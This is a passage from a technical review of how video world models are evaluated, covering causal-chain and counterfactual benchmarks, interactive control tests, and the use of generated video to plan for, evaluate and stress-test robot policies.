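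Each scene has an *event graph*, whose points are visible events and whose arrows lead from each event to the ones it directly causes. For the ball and the domino, an arrow would lead from "the ball hits the domino" to "the domino falls". The 50 graphs contain 267 events and 226 arrows. A language model drafted them, and people corrected the drafts against the simulation.

A program turns the graphs into 872 questions about whether events happen, what order they happen in, whether one directly leads to another, how the chain ends, and whether the scene stays coherent. For each generated video, a VLM that can zoom in and compare frames answers most of the questions, and a separate program that tracks object outlines answers the ones about coherence. Their answers matched a human reviewer's on 89 of 100 questions.

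Li and colleagues gave nine open video generators the first frame and one of three prompts. The first prompt describes only the objects and their physical properties, the second adds the event that starts the chain, and the third describes the whole chain, including its outcome. The table gives averages over the nine models.

| Measure | Objects only | With the first event | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
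| Event score (share of questions right) | 0.193 | 0.242 | 0.325 |
| Spatial overlap with the simulation | 0.194 | 0.216 | 0.258 |
| Overlap when the timing must match | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

Li and colleagues use the overlap measures from Physics-IQ but leave out frames in which neither video shows motion, so a model can't raise its timed score by keeping objects still.

Describing the whole chain in the prompt helped the models show the right events much more than the right motion. For Wan2.2-A14B, the strongest model on overlap, the event score rose from 0.252 to 0.532, but timed overlap rose only from 0.080 to 0.131. Part of the gain in events may come from the models illustrating the prompt, which names the events but doesn't give exact paths or speeds.

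Late starts and wrong speeds explain only part of the low timed overlap. With the fullest prompt, shifting and stretching each video to fit the simulation raised the average from 0.067 to 0.086, and letting the speed vary within a video raised it to 0.104.

Each comparison uses a single simulated run, so even a correct model could score well below 1, especially on the Galton boards.

### Where the chains break

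Li and colleagues examined 90 videos from four of the scenes, covering all nine models, to find out what went wrong first. In 43 videos, the first clear error was a missing or wrong event. In 33, it was a failure of basic consistency, such as an object that changed shape or disappeared. Together these account for 84.4% of the videos. The other 14 first went wrong in the causal path, the order of events or the final state.

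The most common error, in 51 of the 90 videos, was an object moving without a cause. In 12 videos, a later event happened without the step that should have caused it, such as dominoes falling before the ball reached them. Checking only whether the dominoes fell would have missed this error.

CogVideoX often distorted the ramp or seesaw before the chain could start. Wan2.1 and Wan2.2-A14B tended to get further, but then sometimes moved objects back to earlier positions and replayed part of the motion.

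Li and colleagues call missing events and inconsistent scenes "foundational" failures. This label may understate how often causal links fail, because the missing events include intermediate steps. If one domino strikes the next and the second stays up, the error can count as a missing event, but it also breaks the causal chain. The audit does show that many videos fail too early to test the later links.

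### What should change and what should stay

Li and colleagues then made 2,832 variants of the scenes by changing one object at a time. They deleted the object in 326 variants, moved it in 747, resized it in 290 and changed only its mass in 1,469. Using the simulations alone, they chose 225 variants in which the change had a clear visible consequence and ran the generators on those.

A model has to meet two requirements. Motion that depends on the changed object should change, and all other motion should stay the same. To test this, a program marks where anything moves in the original video and in the changed one. It then sorts those places into motion that disappears ($S$), motion that appears ($A$) and motion that both videos share ($P$). With a star for the simulation and a hat for the generator, the two scores are

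$$\text{Effect} = \frac{|S^*\cap\hat S| + |A^*\cap\hat A|}{|S^*\cup\hat S| + |A^*\cup\hat A|}, \qquad \text{Preserve} = \frac{|P^*\cap\hat P|}{|P^*\cup\hat P|}$$

Suppose the tabletop is a row of ten squares. With the domino in place, the ball rolls across squares 1 to 6 and stops, and the domino falls across squares 7 and 8. Without the domino, the ball rolls across all ten. Squares 1 to 8 therefore have motion in both simulations, and squares 9 and 10 have motion only in the simulation without the domino.

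| Generated pair | Effect | Preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in both videos | 1 | 1 |
| Motion in squares 1 to 8 both times | 0 | 1 |
| Motion in squares 1 to 10 both times | 0 | 0.8 |
| Correct first video, but the ball stops after square 4 in the second | 0 | 0.5 |
| Correct, but a cup that covers two other squares also tips over in the second video | 0.5 | 1 |

A model that ignores the change can get full marks on Preserve, so neither score means much without the other. The scores also record where something moved but not which object it was, so squares 7 and 8 count as shared even though the domino moves there in one video and the ball in the other.

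The next table gives the average and the best score of the nine generators for each kind of change.

| Change | Pairs | Effect, average | Effect, best | Preserve, average | Preserve, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete an object | 50 | 0.034 | 0.045 | 0.161 | 0.251 |
| Move it | 50 | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.161 | 0.288 |
| Resize it | 50 | 0.033 | 0.055 | 0.168 | 0.304 |
| Change its mass | 75 | 0.028 | 0.036 | 0.163 | 0.268 |

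The Effect scores are very low for every model. In one scene, moving a domino should have stopped the chain before it reached a fork, but Wan2.2-A14B showed most of the dominoes beyond the fork falling in both videos. In another scene, when a support was missing, Cosmos3-Nano added many new balls.

Li and colleagues conclude from the Preserve scores that the models also disturb motion that should stay the same, but the evidence for this is weaker. A model can only preserve the right motion if it generates that motion, and the average Preserve score of about 0.16 is not far below the 0.194 overlap on unchanged scenes. The Preserve scores could therefore be low mostly because the models get the original scene wrong.

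### The same picture with a different instruction

*What-If World* (Cai, Song and colleagues, May 2026) keeps the first frame the same and changes only the prompt. The benchmark has 319 pairs of prompts for real frames from driving videos and recordings of robot arms. In one pair, a van drives alongside the car carrying the camera. One prompt has the car accelerate hard, and the other has it brake hard. Neither prompt states the result, so the model has to predict which vehicle ends up ahead.

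The pairs vary friction, material, obstacles, and the position, force and timing of an action. Without using a reference video, Gemini 3.1 Pro judges whether the video model carried out the action, whether the motion is physically valid, whether the surroundings stay stable, and whether the outcomes differ as they should. It applies the first three checks to each video separately and again to the pair. Gemini agreed with human labels on 82.3% of decisions, about as often as people agreed with each other (84.0%).

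| Model | Separate videos (%) | Pair, all four checks (%) | Pair, outcome only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine | 69.0 | 51.7 | 45.1 |
| Veo 3.1 | 68.9 | 50.9 | 44.8 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 69.5 | 41.8 | 32.0 |
| Kling 3.0 | 62.0 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Cosmos-Predict2 | 50.8 | 32.9 | 14.7 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 51.7 | 27.0 | 10.7 |

Seedance 2.0 ranked first of the nine models on separate videos but third on pairs. However, the average over four checks overstates the performance of models that ignore the prompt. Two identical videos would score 25%, because they would pass the check on surroundings and fail the other three. The four open models averaged 27.8%, only 2.8 points higher. The outcome column therefore better shows whether a model responds to the change.

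Cai and colleagues argue that testing videos one at a time hides these failures, but their figures suggest that it hides only a small part of them. Both videos passed every separate check in 314 pairs, and the outcome was still wrong in about 26 of these (8.3%). If the 314 come from all nine models, they are about a tenth of the 2,871 pairs in the test. In most of the failed pairs, at least one video had failed a separate check, often because the model hadn't carried out the action.

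The models did best when the change in the prompt led to an obvious change in motion. They got the outcome right in 40.4% of pairs that varied force, compared with 15.3% for timing, 14.2% for friction and 7.4% for an object's mass. Cai and colleagues suggest that the models respond more to what is visible than to hidden properties, since a light cup and a heavy one can look identical. Small differences in outcome are also harder for the judge to see, which could account for some of the gap.

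### Changes that should make little difference

A model can also fail by changing parts of the video that the edit should not affect. If the tester paints the ball blue, the domino should fall exactly as before. *CRONOS* (Begiristain, Dünkel and Kortylewski, 2026) focuses on this kind of failure. It is a benchmark first released in May 2026 and since updated with newer models.

CRONOS has realistic game-engine scenes in which an object falls off an edge, hits another object, or rolls behind something and comes out again. Begiristain and colleagues vary the camera position, the surroundings, the type of object and its appearance, one at a time. A new colour or camera position leaves the physics unchanged. A new object or a higher table can change the motion, but a good model should still predict it equally well.

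Each generated video is compared with three simulated versions that use different physical parameters, and the best match is kept. This is fairer than using a single reference. A video succeeds only if it passes every check on motion, background, appearance, shape and physical plausibility. The best model, MiniMax-H3, succeeded 36% of the time from one starting image. Cosmos3-Super succeeded 30% of the time from five opening frames and 19% from one.

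To measure the response to a change, Begiristain and colleagues generate every video with three random seeds, the numbers that set the starting noise. They then calculate

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \text{average over the measures of } \frac{D_{\text{change}}}{D_{\text{seed}}}$$

Here $D_{\text{change}}$ is the average difference in score between videos that differ in one factor, and $D_{\text{seed}}$ is the average difference between videos that differ only in their seed, taken over all models. A sensitivity of 1 means changing the factor affects quality as much as changing the seed.

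Changing an object's appearance had the smallest effect for most models. But for MAGI-1 and CogVideoX1.5, even changing its colour affected quality at least as much as changing the seed. Moving the camera had a large effect on every model, which suggests that their predictions depend on the viewpoint.

This sensitivity score compares the quality of the videos rather than the videos themselves, so a model that fails equally badly on every version would score low and look consistent. In practice, though, models with higher success rates were generally less sensitive, with a rank correlation of −0.87. Larger models weren't reliably better. The 14-billion-parameter version of Cosmos2.5 did worse than the 2-billion version on nearly every measure.

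### Weak prompts, random noise and unfamiliar scenes

A generator might fail these tests for reasons other than modeling cause and effect poorly, and the three benchmarks account for those reasons differently.

| | CausalCascade | What-If World | CRONOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | An object's presence, position, size or mass | One physical detail in the prompt | Camera, surroundings, object or appearance |
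| What the tester compares | The change in motion with the simulated change | The two videos with each other | The quality of each video with that of the others |
| Protection against random differences | The same seed for both videos | A check that the surroundings match | Three seeds, and a score scaled by the differences between them |
| Scenes | Simple simulated objects | Real frames | Realistic simulations and a few filmed scenes |

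A prompt may convey the change badly. CausalCascade gives masses in kilograms, and video generators were probably trained on few captions that do. But three of its four changes are visible in the first frame, and the models responded to those only slightly better than to a change in mass, so poor communication can't be the main reason for the models' low Effect scores. Li and colleagues also switched off automatic prompt rewriting where they could, so that another model wouldn't alter the instructions.

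The objection is stronger against What-If World, which describes every change in text, than against CRONOS, which shows its changes in the picture and also gives some models a short clip showing the object's speed. What-If World partly addresses the objection by checking separately whether the video shows the prompted action. If a video doesn't show hard braking, the model may not have followed the prompt, which is a different failure from showing hard braking but the wrong stopping place.

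Random noise causes the opposite problem, because two videos can differ even if the change in the prompt had no effect. If a model generates a car's stopping distance at random, regardless of the prompt, the car that should stop sooner will still do so in about half the pairs. What-If World uses one video per prompt, so its check on the surroundings can rule out a changed background but not a chance difference in the action. Its low outcome scores are therefore more convincing than its high ones.

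CausalCascade uses the same seed, which removes one source of random differences. The rest of the video may still change, because even an irrelevant new word in the prompt can alter how the model turns the noise into a video. A stronger control would use several seeds and compare the effect of a change that shouldn't matter with the effect of changing a real cause. CRONOS uses several seeds and includes a change that shouldn't matter, but it scores only quality.

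Unfamiliar graphics could lower the scores on CausalCascade, because its spheres, planks and pegs look unlike most ordinary footage, but they don't explain the failures in the other two tests. What-If World found weak responses with real frames too. Begiristain and colleagues filmed a small set of scenes like their simulated ones and got scores in the same range, with similar errors.

CausalCascade and CRONOS also did not test any closed commercial models. In What-If World, closed models did considerably better than open ones, with an average paired score of 43.1%.

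### Responding to a camera, a keyboard or a sentence

A world simulator also has to respond while someone steers through it. *WorldExam* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,474 cases. Some models take an exact camera path, some take commands like those in a computer game, and others take a written instruction, so the benchmark translates each case into the form the model accepts.

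In the cases about reactions, the input describes only the trigger, such as a person walking forward, and not the expected reaction, such as climbing the stairs ahead or pushing aside a box. GPT-5.5 judges most of these cases from ten frames and a checklist. For camera movement and walking over terrain, a program reconstructs the scene in 3D and measures the paths.

| Best score out of 100 | Camera path | Game-like commands | Written instruction |
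|---|---|---|---|
| Camera follows the instruction | 97.3 | 92.7 | 63.3 |
| Camera returns to the same view | 89.3 | 72.5 | 48.7 |
| Person or object moves as instructed | not tested | 55.5 | 37.3 |
| Movement adapts to the terrain | not tested | 27.5 | 64.4 |
| Touched object reacts | not tested | 33.8 | 76.0 |
| Physical process unfolds correctly | not tested | 33.4 | 63.8 |

Models that take written instructions follow complex movements less precisely than models that take game-like commands, but they show the world's reactions better. *WorldPlay*, a model with game-like commands, steered its camera almost perfectly but scored 26.9 on physical processes. A model that follows a command to move forward may therefore still not show the world responding when the person bumps into something.

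This comparison is limited because only two models with game-like commands could control a visible person or object reliably enough to take the tests of reactions. Some commercial systems also rewrite the prompt before they generate video. If a language model adds "the box slides away", it has predicted the reaction and the video generator only has to draw it. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and keep the rewriting because it is part of the product.

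The camera scores for written instructions also depend on the reconstruction program. When Yang and colleagues used a different one, Veo 3.1's score fell from 40.8 to 21.3, while the leading camera-path model's score hardly changed. Models with direct camera control still generally scored higher, and *iWorld-Bench* (2026) found the same advantage. In its tests, HY-World 1.5 had a trajectory accuracy of 0.747 with discrete commands, compared with 0.595 for CogVideoX with text.

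WorldExam's memory test moves the camera away and back, then compares the returned view with the first frame. The best model, NeoVerse, rebuilds the scene in three dimensions from the input, which makes it easier to draw the same view again. But these scenes are static, so a model can pass by reproducing the first frame. In a room with a burning candle, that would be wrong, because the candle should have burned down a little while the camera was away.

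### Processes that continue out of view

*MemoBench* (Chen, 2026) tests whether a model keeps a process going while the camera is turned away, as a real candle would keep burning. In each clip, an object moves or changes in view, leaves the frame as the camera turns, and later returns. The model has to show the object in its new state, such as a shorter candle or ice that has melted further.

The benchmark has 360 reference clips, according to *世界模型评测的最大盲区，被这个新基准捅破了* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A game engine produced 196 of them, and the researchers filmed the other 164. The filmed clips cover 30 processes that are hard to simulate accurately, such as dissolving, burning, spreading liquids and collapsing foam. Annotators marked the frames in which the object had fully disappeared and those in which it had fully returned, so each stage can be scored separately.

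One score uses an object detector, SAM-3, to check whether the object comes back. None of the ten models scored above 0.6 out of 1. Even a high score wouldn't show that the model had kept the process going, because the detector would still recognize an ice cube that came back without having melted.

Yes-or-no questions about the object's identity, path and state test this more directly. Among models that turned the camera away, the best score was 55.6 out of 100. LTX-Video scored 57.0, but its camera hardly moved, so the object never had to come back into view. The draft questions were balanced between "yes" and "no" answers. If that balance survived later filtering, a judge that always answered "yes" would give any video about 50, so 55.6 is a weak result.

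机器之心 also reports a count of errors by the model LingBot-World. The most common error was an invented background in simulated scenes and, in filmed scenes, an object that reappeared looking like a different one. When an object changes this way, a tester can't judge how far the process has advanced, because it's no longer clear that the video shows the same object.

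## Using the model as a simulator for robots and other agents

A tester can also give the generated video to a robot or another agent and score how well the agent does with it. The video's visual strengths and flaws, such as a wrong shadow, then affect the score only if they change the agent's decisions.

Agents and their testers use generated video in three ways. Suppose a robot arm has to stop the ball before it reaches the domino. The generator can make a video of the arm stopping the ball, and a second model, an *action decoder*, works out the movements the arm must carry out to reproduce it. The agent can also plan by generating the results of several possible movements and carrying out the one that leaves the domino standing. Finally, if the arm already has a *policy*, the part of a robot that chooses its actions, a tester can run the policy inside the generated scene to estimate how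 often it would succeed on real hardware.

Planning and policy evaluation usually run in a *closed loop*, where the agent's actions change what it sees next and the agent reacts to that. A planning agent observes its real surroundings again after each move. In policy evaluation, the policy receives only generated video after the first frame, so the model's mistakes carry over from one step to the next.

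### Turning video into actions

*WorldSimBench* (Qin, Shi and colleagues, ICML 2025) tests video generators in two ways. The visual test uses a judge model, which the researchers trained on detailed human feedback they had collected on videos. The second test converts the generated videos into control signals and checks whether these are correct in a changing environment. The benchmark covers driving, robot manipulation and an open-ended environment.

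The same video can do well when people judge it and badly when a robot acts on it. If a gripper closes a centimetre to the left of a cup and the cup rises anyway, a viewer may not notice, but a robot that copies the movement will lift nothing. The robot test has a weakness too, because the decoder that turns the video into actions may have caused the failure, not the video.

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models on tasks for a two-armed robot in the physics simulator RoboTwin 2.0. It scored each model by averaging 16 automatic measures of its videos, ranging from sharpness to how closely the robot's arm follows the recorded path.

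Six of the models also went through two practical tests. In the first, each model generated 25 examples of a task, a decoder supplied the actions, and a policy called $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on them. In the second, the robot carried out the decoded actions directly. Shang and colleagues call the second test action planning, but the model doesn't compare alternatives, so it tests how well the video can be turned into actions. The table gives success rates in per cent for adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell.

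| Model | Policy trained on its data: bottle | Policy trained on its data: bell | Direct control: bottle | Direct control: bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 45 | 71 | 20 | 21 |
| RoboMaster | 7 | 68 | 8 | 20 |
| Vidar | 13 | 53 | 2 | 19 |
| Wan 2.2 | 15 | 41 | 12 | 20 |
| TesserAct | 1 | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Genie Envisioner | 7 | 21 | 10 | 20 |

With real training data, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 77% of the time with the bottle and 66% with the bell. WoW and RoboMaster beat the bell result by at most five percentage points over 100 attempts, which could be chance.

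The averaged video score had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the success of policies trained on the model's data, and 0.360 with success in direct control. Shang and colleagues conclude that good-looking video isn't necessarily useful. This is plausible, but with six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant, so the two lower figures are too uncertain to show how strongly video quality and usefulness are related.

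The choice of decoder may matter as much as the video. Under direct control, five of the six models succeeded at the bell task 19% to 21% of the time, although policies trained on their data ranged from 21% to 71%. The similar direct-control scores suggest a shared limit, such as the decoder's design. The decoder also uses the model's internal features instead of the finished video, so the test doesn't score exactly what a viewer would see.

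### Robot videos without a robot

It takes less work to leave out the agent and judge only whether a video shows a robot doing its task properly. *Rethinking Video Generation Model for the Embodied World* (Deng, Pan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called RBench, which has 650 pairs of a starting image and a task. Each of 25 models generated three videos per pair. VLM judges check for errors such as an object that moves with the gripper without touching it, or a robot that puts down something it never picked up. Other programs measure how much and how smoothly the robot moves.

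Wan 2.6, a commercial model, scored highest, at 0.607 out of 1. The best open model, Wan2.2-A14B, scored 0.507, and Cosmos 2.5, which NVIDIA built for robotics and similar uses, scored 0.464. Sora 2 Pro scored 0.362. Vidar and UnifoLM-WMA-0, which specialise in particular robots, came last.

To check the scores, 30 people compared pairs of videos from ten of the models. The rank correlation between their preferences and RBench was 0.96, and only three pairs of neighbouring models were in a different order. However, the ten models' scores range from 0.256 to 0.570, and models with such different scores are easier to rank than models with similar ones.

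Agreement with human judgments also doesn't show that a robot could use the videos. Vidar scored 0.206 on RBench, far below either version of Wan 2.2. But in WorldArena, policies trained on data from Vidar did about as well as those trained on data from Wan 2.2. Shang and colleagues had first fine-tuned the models on RoboTwin footage where they could, which may have removed much of Vidar's disadvantage. Deng and colleagues plan to add closed-loop tests that use decoded actions to RBench.

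### Planning inside the model

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests planning directly. The agent proposes several plans, the world model generates a video of each, and the agent scores the videos and carries out the highest-scoring plan. It then observes its surroundings and repeats the process. The tests run in conventional simulators, so the testers can measure success exactly.

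The table shows results for an agent that uses a VLM to make decisions. The last column gives the best result among the world models tested on each task, so it somewhat overstates how well the models do overall.

| Task | Agent alone | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a partly hidden object (% correct) | 50.3 | 64.8 |
| Find the place where a photo was taken (% reached) | 35.4 | 46.5 |
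| Explore a building and answer a question (score) | 45.7 | 48.6 |
| Handle objects with a robot arm (% success) | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The models helped most when the agent had to predict how a scene would look from another position. They hardly helped with the robot arm, where the agent needs to know what happens on contact. The gain there was two points, or four of 200 attempts.

The gain also depends on the agent. The same world model, a version of Stable Video Diffusion (SVD) trained further on robot data, raised a weaker policy for the arm from 24.0% to 44.7%, a gain of about 21 points instead of two. A test with only one of these agents could make the model look nearly useless or very valuable, depending on which one was used. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that success in a closed loop also requires good exploration, search and a well-specified goal, so a failure may not come from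 the model's predictions.

Visual quality predicted the agent's success poorly. Zhang and colleagues measured visual quality with two programs that predict human preferences, and some models with high scores helped the agent little. Success rose more clearly with controllability, their term for how closely the generated view resembles what the agent would really see after the same action. Training Wan2.1 on examples of actions and their results raised its score on the recognition task from 58.3% to 62.6%.

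They conclude that controllability matters more than visual quality. But the best recognition score came from Runway Gen4, which takes only text instructions and had none of this extra training. A strong general model can apparently make up for coarse controls, at least when the agent only needs to look around.

Raising the average number of simulated futures per attempt from 3 to 11 also raised the success rate with SVD from 53.4% to 61.0%. A model's score therefore depends partly on how much computing time the tester allows.

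*World Reasoning Arena* (2026) tests planning with a similar procedure in 15 household scenes and 47 tabletop scenes. It finds that planning improves significantly only with models whose videos give the planner usable information about the results of its actions. The paper describes PAN as the most balanced model, but PAN's developers also created the benchmark.

### Estimating how well a policy will do

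Testing robot policies on hardware is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 trials. A simulator that predicted the results would save much of that time and let developers test dangerous situations without risk.

The Gemini Robotics team at Google DeepMind describes such a simulator in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to generate what the robot's four cameras would record, given a starting image and a sequence of robot poses. The policy chooses its next actions based on the generated images, and the simulator uses those actions to generate the next images.

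The team tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had spelling mistakes or were in another language. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded. The study used more than 1,600 real trials for comparison, including later tests with altered scenes. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its predicted success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones but were too low.

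The team then used an image editor to change the background, add small or large soft toys as distractions, or replace the object that the robot had to handle. It rebuilt the edited scenes in the real world to check the predictions. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86. This is not statistically significant with so few conditions, but the simulator correctly predicted that new objects would cause the most trouble and distractions the least. The videos also suggested that new objects caused trouble because the robot reached for the wrong thing, such as a banana when it was told to pick up an unfamiliar pink brush.

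Studies of this kind often report a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which shows how costly the ranking errors are. For $n$ policies with real success rates $R_i$ and predicted rates $\hat{R}_i$, it is

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_j\, |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[(\hat{R}_i < \hat{R}_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\right]$$

Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) finds the wrongly ordered pair with the largest real difference for each policy, then averages these differences across policies. Zero means the whole ranking is right. The Veo study reports an MMRV of 0.06 for the strongest policy's results across the altered scenes, so at least two of the conditions were out of order.

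### Three policies and a generous simulator

Suppose a simulator produces these results:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 55% | 25 points |
| B | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| C | 60% | 80% | 20 points |

The ranking is correct, so the MMRV is zero, and the correlation is 0.997. But the simulated success rates are almost 22 points too high on average. If the simulator had swapped B and C in the ranking, each would have a violation of 0.10, and the MMRV would be $(0 + 0.10 + 0.10)/3 = 0.067$.

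This simulator is good enough for deciding which policy to develop further or try first on a real robot, but not for deciding whether C is ready for use in a factory. If the factory requires 75% success, C would meet that requirement in the simulator but not in reality, where it fails twice as often as predicted.

A developer could run some real trials and subtract the average overstatement from later predictions. For C, this gives about 58%, close to the truth. But the correction works only if the error stays about the same for new policies and tasks. If the simulator overstated the result for a new policy D by 35 points, D could appear better than C when it is worse.

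### Later simulators

Several studies from 2026 report even higher correlations. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested six policies in 90 real sessions each, and its simulator reached a correlation of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002. However, the simulator received the policy's actions for each session as a fixed sequence, so the policy never had to react to generated images. *RoboWorld* (2026) does run its policies in a closed loop. Its ranking of eight policies closely matched a leaderboard of real trials, and the comparison took 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The match improved with the number of trials.

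A high correlation doesn't guarantee that the simulator finds the best policy. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares two world models on eight policies, using a conventional simulator as the standard. One model, a version of Wan2.2, had a correlation of 0.91 but rated the best policy slightly below the next two. The true success rates of these three policies were 85%, 82% and 79%, and the model estimated them at about 67%, 69% and 67%. The correlation was still high because the eight policies' true success rates ranged from 29% to 85%, and the model could easily distinguish the weak ones from the strong. *PrimeSim*'s own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points.

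WorldArena also tests policy evaluation, using five versions of $\pi_{0.5}$. *BWM* (2026) reports correlations on this test from 0.483 for Cosmos-Predict 2.5 to 0.986 for Ctrl-World, with its own model at 0.978. Five policies are far too few to separate the top two. The low score for Cosmos is more informative, because in Shang and colleagues' measurements its videos resembled real ones about as closely as Ctrl-World's did. But the robot arm in its videos followed the correct path much less accurately (0.29 against 0.48). This fits the finding from planning that responding correctly to actions matters more than looking realistic.

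The direction of the error varies. Veo underestimated success rates, while both simulators in the original WorldArena study overestimated them. The two in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also overestimated them, and the one in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) did so slightly. *DreamTrue* (2026) identifies one cause of overestimation, which is that other simulators often showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. This inflates the results of weak policies most, because they fail more grasps. *DreamTrue*'s extra training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 points.

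Many of these studies also use a VLM to judge whether the robot succeeded, but even the best judge in WFM-Eval disagreed with people on about a quarter of robot videos. *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026) therefore tests its judge separately, by whether it correctly identifies what each video shows, even if the real robot would have done something else. Without this check, a judge that counts too many failures as successes could offset a simulator that generates too many failures, making both look accurate.

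As *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* points out, a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. If cups in the simulator stick to a gripper that misses them, a careless policy looks as good as a careful one. A developer who keeps choosing policies by their simulated scores could end up selecting policies that exploit such errors.

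### Errors that build up

A world model usually generates a long rollout in segments, each starting from the end of the one before. Ma and colleagues collected 324,000 segments from entries to a public competition and joined them into episodes of 20 to 30 segments. If each segment has an independent 2% chance of an error that changes the outcome, such as a cup disappearing from the gripper, only about 60% of 25-segment episodes will have no such error. But an early error can make later ones more likely, because the policy reacts to the wrong scene and the model continues from it.

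When Ma and colleagues compared rollouts with real recordings over 40 seconds, general video models such as Wan and Cosmos often started well, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects lost their identity. Giving the model a memory that always includes the first frame helped. The eight-second episodes in the Veo study avoid much of this problem but leave out longer tasks. The Gemini Robotics team lists consistent episodes of a minute or more as future work. These errors affect a planning agent less because it observes its real surroundings again before each new plan.

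Ma and colleagues also had people score full episodes from 0 to 3, and visual quality predicted this score well, with an average correlation of 0.78. Some of that correlation comes from the scoring rule, which gives two points for the correct outcome and one for looking right, so the result contradicts WorldArena and *World-in-World* less than it seems to. Two measures of visual stability had negative correlations with the score, −0.45 for a steady background and −0.42 for steady textures. A video that never changes does well on both measures but doesn't show the effects of the robot's actions.

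### Looking for unsafe behaviour

The Gemini Robotics team also used its simulator for *red teaming*, the deliberate search for harmful behaviour. The team created tabletop scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, and used the model Gemini 2.5 Pro to keep only those where someone would have to watch the robot to know whether the task was safe. It then ran the strongest policy in those scenes.

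In one simulated scene, a person's hand was near a red block. The robot was told to grab the block quickly, and it touched the hand. In another, it closed a laptop with scissors still on it, which could have broken the screen. The team rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This shows that the simulator can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt. The study gives examples but no detection rate, so it doesn't show how many hazards the simulator misses.

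Missed hazards make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a robot spills hot liquid in one of every 100 runs. Even if the simulator reproduces this rate, 80 simulated runs have a 45% chance of showing no spill. If the simulator never shows spills, more runs won't help. The omission changes the policy's success rate by at most one percentage point, so the correlation between simulated and real success rates could still be nearly perfect.

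*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for rare failures. The tester describes a bad outcome, such as "the coffee beans spill", and a VLM estimates whether the generated video shows it. The method adjusts the generator's starting noise to make that outcome more likely. It also keeps the noise close to what the generator normally receives, because unusual noise can produce impossible videos.

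In tests on driving and robot manipulation, this raised the share of dangerous or failing actions that the simulator detected from 54% to 94%. Avoiding those actions raised a robot policy's success rate from 39% to 71%. Seo and colleagues also tried the method on a simple simulated car whose steering sometimes reversed at random. They could calculate which crashes were possible in this setup, and the method steered the model towards a crash only when one could happen.

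The search tests whether a failure is possible, so it can't replace an estimate of how often the failure happens. It can also find only outcomes that the world model has learned to generate. If the training videos contain only successful pours, the model may be unable to generate a realistic spill.

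## What happens when the same abilities are tested both ways

A model that correctly answers a question about a scene can fail when asked to generate it. A model can also generate a convincing scene and then answer a simple question about it incorrectly. Neither result means that one of the tests is faulty.

### Why the results can differ

A model can score lower on rollouts than on questions even when it is equally accurate on each detail, because a question covers only part of a scene while a rollout has to show all of it. If a scene has 20 independent details and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will answer a question about a single detail correctly 95% of the time, but only 36% of its rollouts will have all 20 right.

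Generating can also be the easier task, because the generator controls what it shows. A tester who writes questions can pick the hardest detail, such as which of two nearly simultaneous contacts came first. A generator can avoid the problem by leaving a second between the contacts. It also needs to produce only one correct outcome, whereas a model judging a video has to recognise unfamiliar outcomes as possible or impossible.

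A single generated video may also fail to show what the generator has learned. Another random seed could produce a better video, and researchers using probes have decoded information about plausibility from inside generators that still produce impossible videos.

Many comparisons change the model along with the test. In Principia, for instance, the VLMs that judged videos were not the models that generated them. If Gemini does better than Wan, the reason could be its size or training data rather than the kind of test. Studies that test one model in both ways avoid this problem.

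### Valid turns and an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested text-generating models on sequences for which they could calculate exactly which continuations were correct. They took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, worked out routes between them, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks through the city.

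All three models scored well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted turns followed a real street, and a linear probe could read the taxi's current intersection from their activations more than 90% of the time. When the shortest-route model generated routes between new pairs of places, 97% were the shortest possible.

Vafa and colleagues use a variant of the game Connect 4 to explain why valid next steps are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

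Their own test compares what a model allows after two different routes. If both routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the same continuations should be possible. If they lead to different places, some continuation should be possible after one route but not after the other. Let $D$ be all the continuations that are possible only after route 1. Let $B$ be the shortest of these, meaning that every shorter part from the start is possible after both routes. With a star for the real map and a hat for the model, the scores are

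$$\text{Precision} = \frac{|\hat B \cap D^*|}{|\hat B|}, \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{|B^* \cap \hat D|}{|B^*|}$$

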